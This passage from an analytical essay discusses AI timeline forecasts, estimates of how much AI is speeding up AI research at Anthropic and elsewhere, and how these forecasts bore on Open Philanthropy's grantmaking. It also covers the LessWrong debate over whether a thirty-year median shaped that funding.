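The growth rates are measurements, but the lower requirement depends on a guess about the automated share in 2024 and an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude. Changing the guess from 2.5% to 1% raises the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The assumed distance from 1% to 100% automation has a much larger effect. The re-run uses six orders of magnitude, but its conservative scenario uses eight, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP and delays full automation to the mid-2030s.

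### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In the re-run's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all by the end of 2028. AI's help barely changes the overall pace of progress in the scenario until 2028, partly because its method leaves AI's contribution to research out of the year-by-year figures until shortly before full automation.

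The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

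If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast. Davidson's formula would then imply that AI has automated between 18% and 44% of the research tasks. This conversion is crude, because progress on benchmarks is not the same as research output, but it fits the re-run's 20% for the end of 2026. It also suggests that the feedback loop started well before 2028.

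The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which would put the automated share between about 9% and 24%. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

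In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

Data from inside other companies are less striking. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and its original chart showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's tasks also lengthened much more slowly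 between June and October than in the extrapolations.

One explanation is that AI has automated some kinds of research work much more than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgement than on coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

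In Davidson's formula, the tasks AI can't do limit the benefit from the ones it can. But his model has one scale for capability, so it can't represent AI that is excellent at coding but bad at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, treats the two skills separately. It keeps effective compute and the feedback loop but drops the comparison with brains. It extrapolates METR's task lengths to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and then models how AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the programming milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

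The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds a more direct method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The update also adds training time, which the group's earlier work left out. A better algorithm improves AI abilities only after someone trains a model with it, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson's model leaves out the delay too, and the omission matters most for his takeoffs of under a year and for the short step from AGI to superintelligence.

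## How the estimates bore on grants

A timeline affects how fast a funder should spend. Grants made after transformative AI has arrived may come too late to influence how developers build it, so an earlier date favours larger grants now. It also affects which grants are worth making. If a funder paid for a five-year doctorate starting in 2021, the student would finish in 2026 and have 24 years to work on the problem if transformative AI arrived in 2050, or ten if it arrived in 2036. If it arrived in 2028, the student would have only two years, and the money would have achieved more if it had gone to people who already had the skills.

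Takeoff speed affects how much preparation can wait until the danger is clear, which is one of Davidson's reasons for studying it. If takeoff is slow, a funder can keep money in reserve, see which companies and methods matter, and then pay for research on them, much of it done by AI. If takeoff is fast, nearly all the preparation has to happen before the danger is clear.

The same goes for governments. Suppose a new policy institute needs two years to hire staff and draft proposals, and a legislature needs three more to pass a law and set up a regulator. If the institute were funded when AI reached the 20% mark, the regulator would open well before the end of a twelve-year takeoff, which is near the slow end of Davidson's simulations. In his median case of three years, it would open two years after AI could do all cognitive work, unless the institute had been funded earlier.

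### Why the median can mislead

Most arguments about timelines compare medians, but a funder may care more about the chance of an early date. Take Cotra's 2020 figure of 15% by 2036, and suppose the funder has to choose between two grants of the same size. The first helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and then it does six units of good. The second helps only if the technology arrives later, and then it does one unit. (For simplicity, count the chance that it never arrives as "later".)

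early grant: 0.15 × 6 = 0.90

late grant: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

The early grant has a slightly higher expected value, even though it will probably achieve nothing. Moving the median from 2050 to 2070 would not change this if the 15% probability stayed the same. Lowering that probability to 10% would make the late grant the better choice, because the early grant would then be worth 0.60 and the late one 0.90.

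If the probability of an early date is p, the early grant is the better choice when money does more than (1 − p)/p times as much good in the early case as in the late one.

| Estimate | Chance of an early date | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky in 2016, within 20 years | at least 10% | 9 at most |
| Cotra's model in 2020, by 2036 | 15% | 5.7 |
| Cotra in 2022, by 2036 | 35% | 1.9 |

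Cotra's two-year revision moved her median by only a decade, but it cut the break-even multiple by two-thirds.

The multiple of six is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Money might do more good in early scenarios because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra researcher adds more, and because the dangerous systems would be more like the ones researchers can study today. But early arrival leaves less time for any project to produce results, and for slow projects such as training students the multiple could easily be below one. The multiple also falls as more money goes to early scenarios, since funders make the best grants first. So the calculation supports moving part of a budget toward early scenarios, and working out how much would take a much more detailed model.

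### The bets that came before the models

Karnofsky argued in 2016 that AI deserved priority because it might arrive within twenty years, four years before Cotra's report and seven before Davidson's. He was deciding how much priority to give AI when the field had few other funders, which is easier than deciding how to divide an AI budget between early and late scenarios. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Neither report can have caused these early commitments, but both could have affected the size and direction of later ones.

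Karnofsky also acted without waiting for experts to agree. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, he pointed out that outside specialists had reviewed the technical reports he relied on, and that machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's. But he conceded that there was no robust expert consensus behind even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, as there is behind acting on climate change.

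Cotra also worked on how good a grant has to be. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she described trying to estimate the value of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" for longtermist work, meaning work to protect the far future. A funder with a fixed sum should make a grant today only if it does more good than the last grant it would otherwise make, perhaps decades later. The value of that last dollar therefore sets a minimum standard for all earlier grants. Timelines affect this value because money unspent when transformative AI arrives may be worth much less. If that is likely, the last dollar is worth less, and the funder should lower its standard and spend faster.

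Open Philanthropy had to set such a standard quickly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, taking with it another large funder of longtermist work. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area. Karnofsky announced the end of the pause in January 2023, with a higher standard based on a plan to make the money last for decades.

A funder that plans to spend its money over decades is making a substantial bet on AI timelines. Suppose it spreads its money evenly over thirty years from the start of 2023, and transformative AI arrives at the start of 2036 after a three-year takeoff. When the takeoff begins, the funder has spent a third of its money and has three years to make the grants it had planned for the next twenty. A slow takeoff would make that plan much safer, because the funder could speed up its grantmaking once the signs were clear. The choice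 of spending horizon therefore depends on both timelines and takeoff speed, the quantities that Cotra and Davidson set out to estimate.

### Whether a thirty-year median controlled the money

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that the forecasts had done real damage, and asked insiders to prove him wrong. He believed that two beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: that the median date for AGI was at least thirty years off, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was 10% or less. He cited Cotra's report as an example of the first belief and, for the second, a report by Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%.

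He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view. By his account, they also said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those premises.

For a rebuttal, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or worse fears had directed substantial sums before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count private debate among staff or a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling people heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of the ship going down as early as next week.

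Nearly all the answers are recollections, written three years or more after the events. Rohin Shah accepted Yudkowsky's description of the beliefs in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wrote that if you had to assign views to the whole organisation around 2020, a thirty-year median and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But he thought these views had made little difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people almost always want to act on the shorter timelines and higher risks because they can influence those cases most.

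Shah had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. His view of the danger was close to the one he attributed to Open Philanthropy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed a roughly 90% chance that, even without extra effort from longtermists, advanced AI would not drive humanity extinct by working against it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another grantee, remembered the beliefs differently. He recalled that many staff had median timelines under thirty years and put the risk of ruin above 10%. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the ones Yudkowsky described. He also thought the funder's programme would have looked completely different if it had simply done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than thirty years away and the risk was under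 10%. His evidence on timing was Karnofsky's 2016 statement, and he acknowledged that he had presented no similar evidence about the risk.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone probably dies. By this account, at least one grantmaker was a pessimist well before ChatGPT, though he was writing in retrospect.

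Yudkowsky objected to Shlegeris that preparing for an early date "just in case" might do more harm than good. He argued that a funder who thinks the danger is distant and probably survivable ends up paying for papers that make things worse. Shlegeris thought this badly misdescribed the staff.

Yudkowsky and Shlegeris were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky wanted to know whose beliefs influenced the spending, while Shlegeris was describing which scenarios the grants were meant for. A committee whose members all expect AGI in 2055 can still spend most of its budget on the possibility of AGI in 2030, if they think grants would accomplish much more in that case. If Shlegeris remembers the grants correctly, a thirty-year median did not control them in any important way. Someone could test this by recording which scenarios each grant from 2016 to 2022 was meant for, but neither man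 offered such a count.

The size of at least one grant to MIRI seems to have depended on concern about reputation rather than on AI timelines. Another commenter cited Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant, in which the funder considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger one would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics had told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI were cranks and bad to associate with. Concern about reputation could therefore reduce a grant to MIRI by up to two-thirds.

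### Shorter timelines near the funder

Yudkowsky's charge also covered "Oxford EA", the effective altruists around Oxford University. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, replied with evidence from the time. In an exercise he ran in 2017, eight staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their beliefs about when AGI would arrive. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of that list is 2034, only 17 years after the exercise.

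The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill recalled that, at about the same time, close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had AI timelines of ten to twenty years. He had the impression that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

One LessWrong commenter described a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that openness would convince others that AI was important to get into without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, Open Philanthropy's published forecasts are a poor guide to what its advisers believed. It would also support part of Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about the beliefs the funder promoted as well as those it paid for.

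Davidson's report, with a median of 2043, was the obvious counterexample to the claim about publicity. But it came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that Open Philanthropy held it back until short timelines were respectable. Someone who helped engineer the model replied that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking robustness, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Shah added that no large, dysfunctional organisation could have changed its strategy and pushed a finished report through its bureaucracy in two months.

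This shows that ChatGPT did not prompt the report. It does not show whether a spreadsheet in 2021 affected any funding, which was the test Yudkowsky had set.

### Karnofsky's defence

The most authoritative reply came from Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In November 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and said he could sympathise with someone who put the 2036 figure as high as 50%. By the time of the dispute, he thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. He granted that his earlier estimates might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

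Karnofsky disputed that bad forecasts had led to bad grants. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without a full probability distribution over its future price. A 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him like plenty of reason for urgency. He said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing those things.

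He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) and less effort on policy. He recalled that some treated the amount of money granted as a score to maximise. He did not want more of that attitude, even assuming AGI was a year away.

This is a good defence of the decision to act on AI early, but a weaker defence of how the money was divided, because a range of 10–50% is wide. To break even with a grant for later scenarios, a grant for early ones has to do nine times as much good in its scenarios if their probability is 10%, but only as much good if it is 50%. If Karnofsky's choices held up across that range, then Cotra's and Davidson's estimates had less influence on grants than the effort behind them would suggest.

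### Whether funding shaped the forecasts

Yudkowsky suspected that influence also ran the other way, with researchers learning what the funder believed and telling it what it wanted to hear. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy trying hard to prevent this. When he was at the Berkeley centre, he asked one of its staff for an opinion on some question, and they refused because they didn't want grantees fitting their views to the funder's. Shah was frustrated and argued about it. He accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway, and thought that some communities did defer to Open Philanthropy, though more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money.

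Yudkowsky claimed that a group of superforecasters hired by a grantmaker had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he saw this as an example of forecasters pleasing the client. A commenter checked the 2022 tournament and found that they had given it at least a 5% chance. The commenter also pointed out that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, so they should have predicted faster progress if they had been trying to match its views.

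Yudkowsky answered that a funder can reward a particular kind of disagreement. He cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, which invited people to change its mind about AI. He said all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and he thought this had been predictable. One winning essay argued from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and another argued that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default.

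The commenter was unconvinced, because a funder might just as easily want forecasters to be more extreme than itself, so that its own views look moderate. The commenter also believed that Open Philanthropy would not have run the contest if FTX's charitable arm had not started one and then collapsed, and had the impression that the staff were not excited by the entries. The judges could also have chosen the winners fairly. If many staff already had short timelines, as Shlegeris and MacAskill remember, an essay arguing for longer ones was most likely to challenge them. To tell favouritism from fair judging, you would need to check whether the losing entries included any strong essays for shorter timelines.
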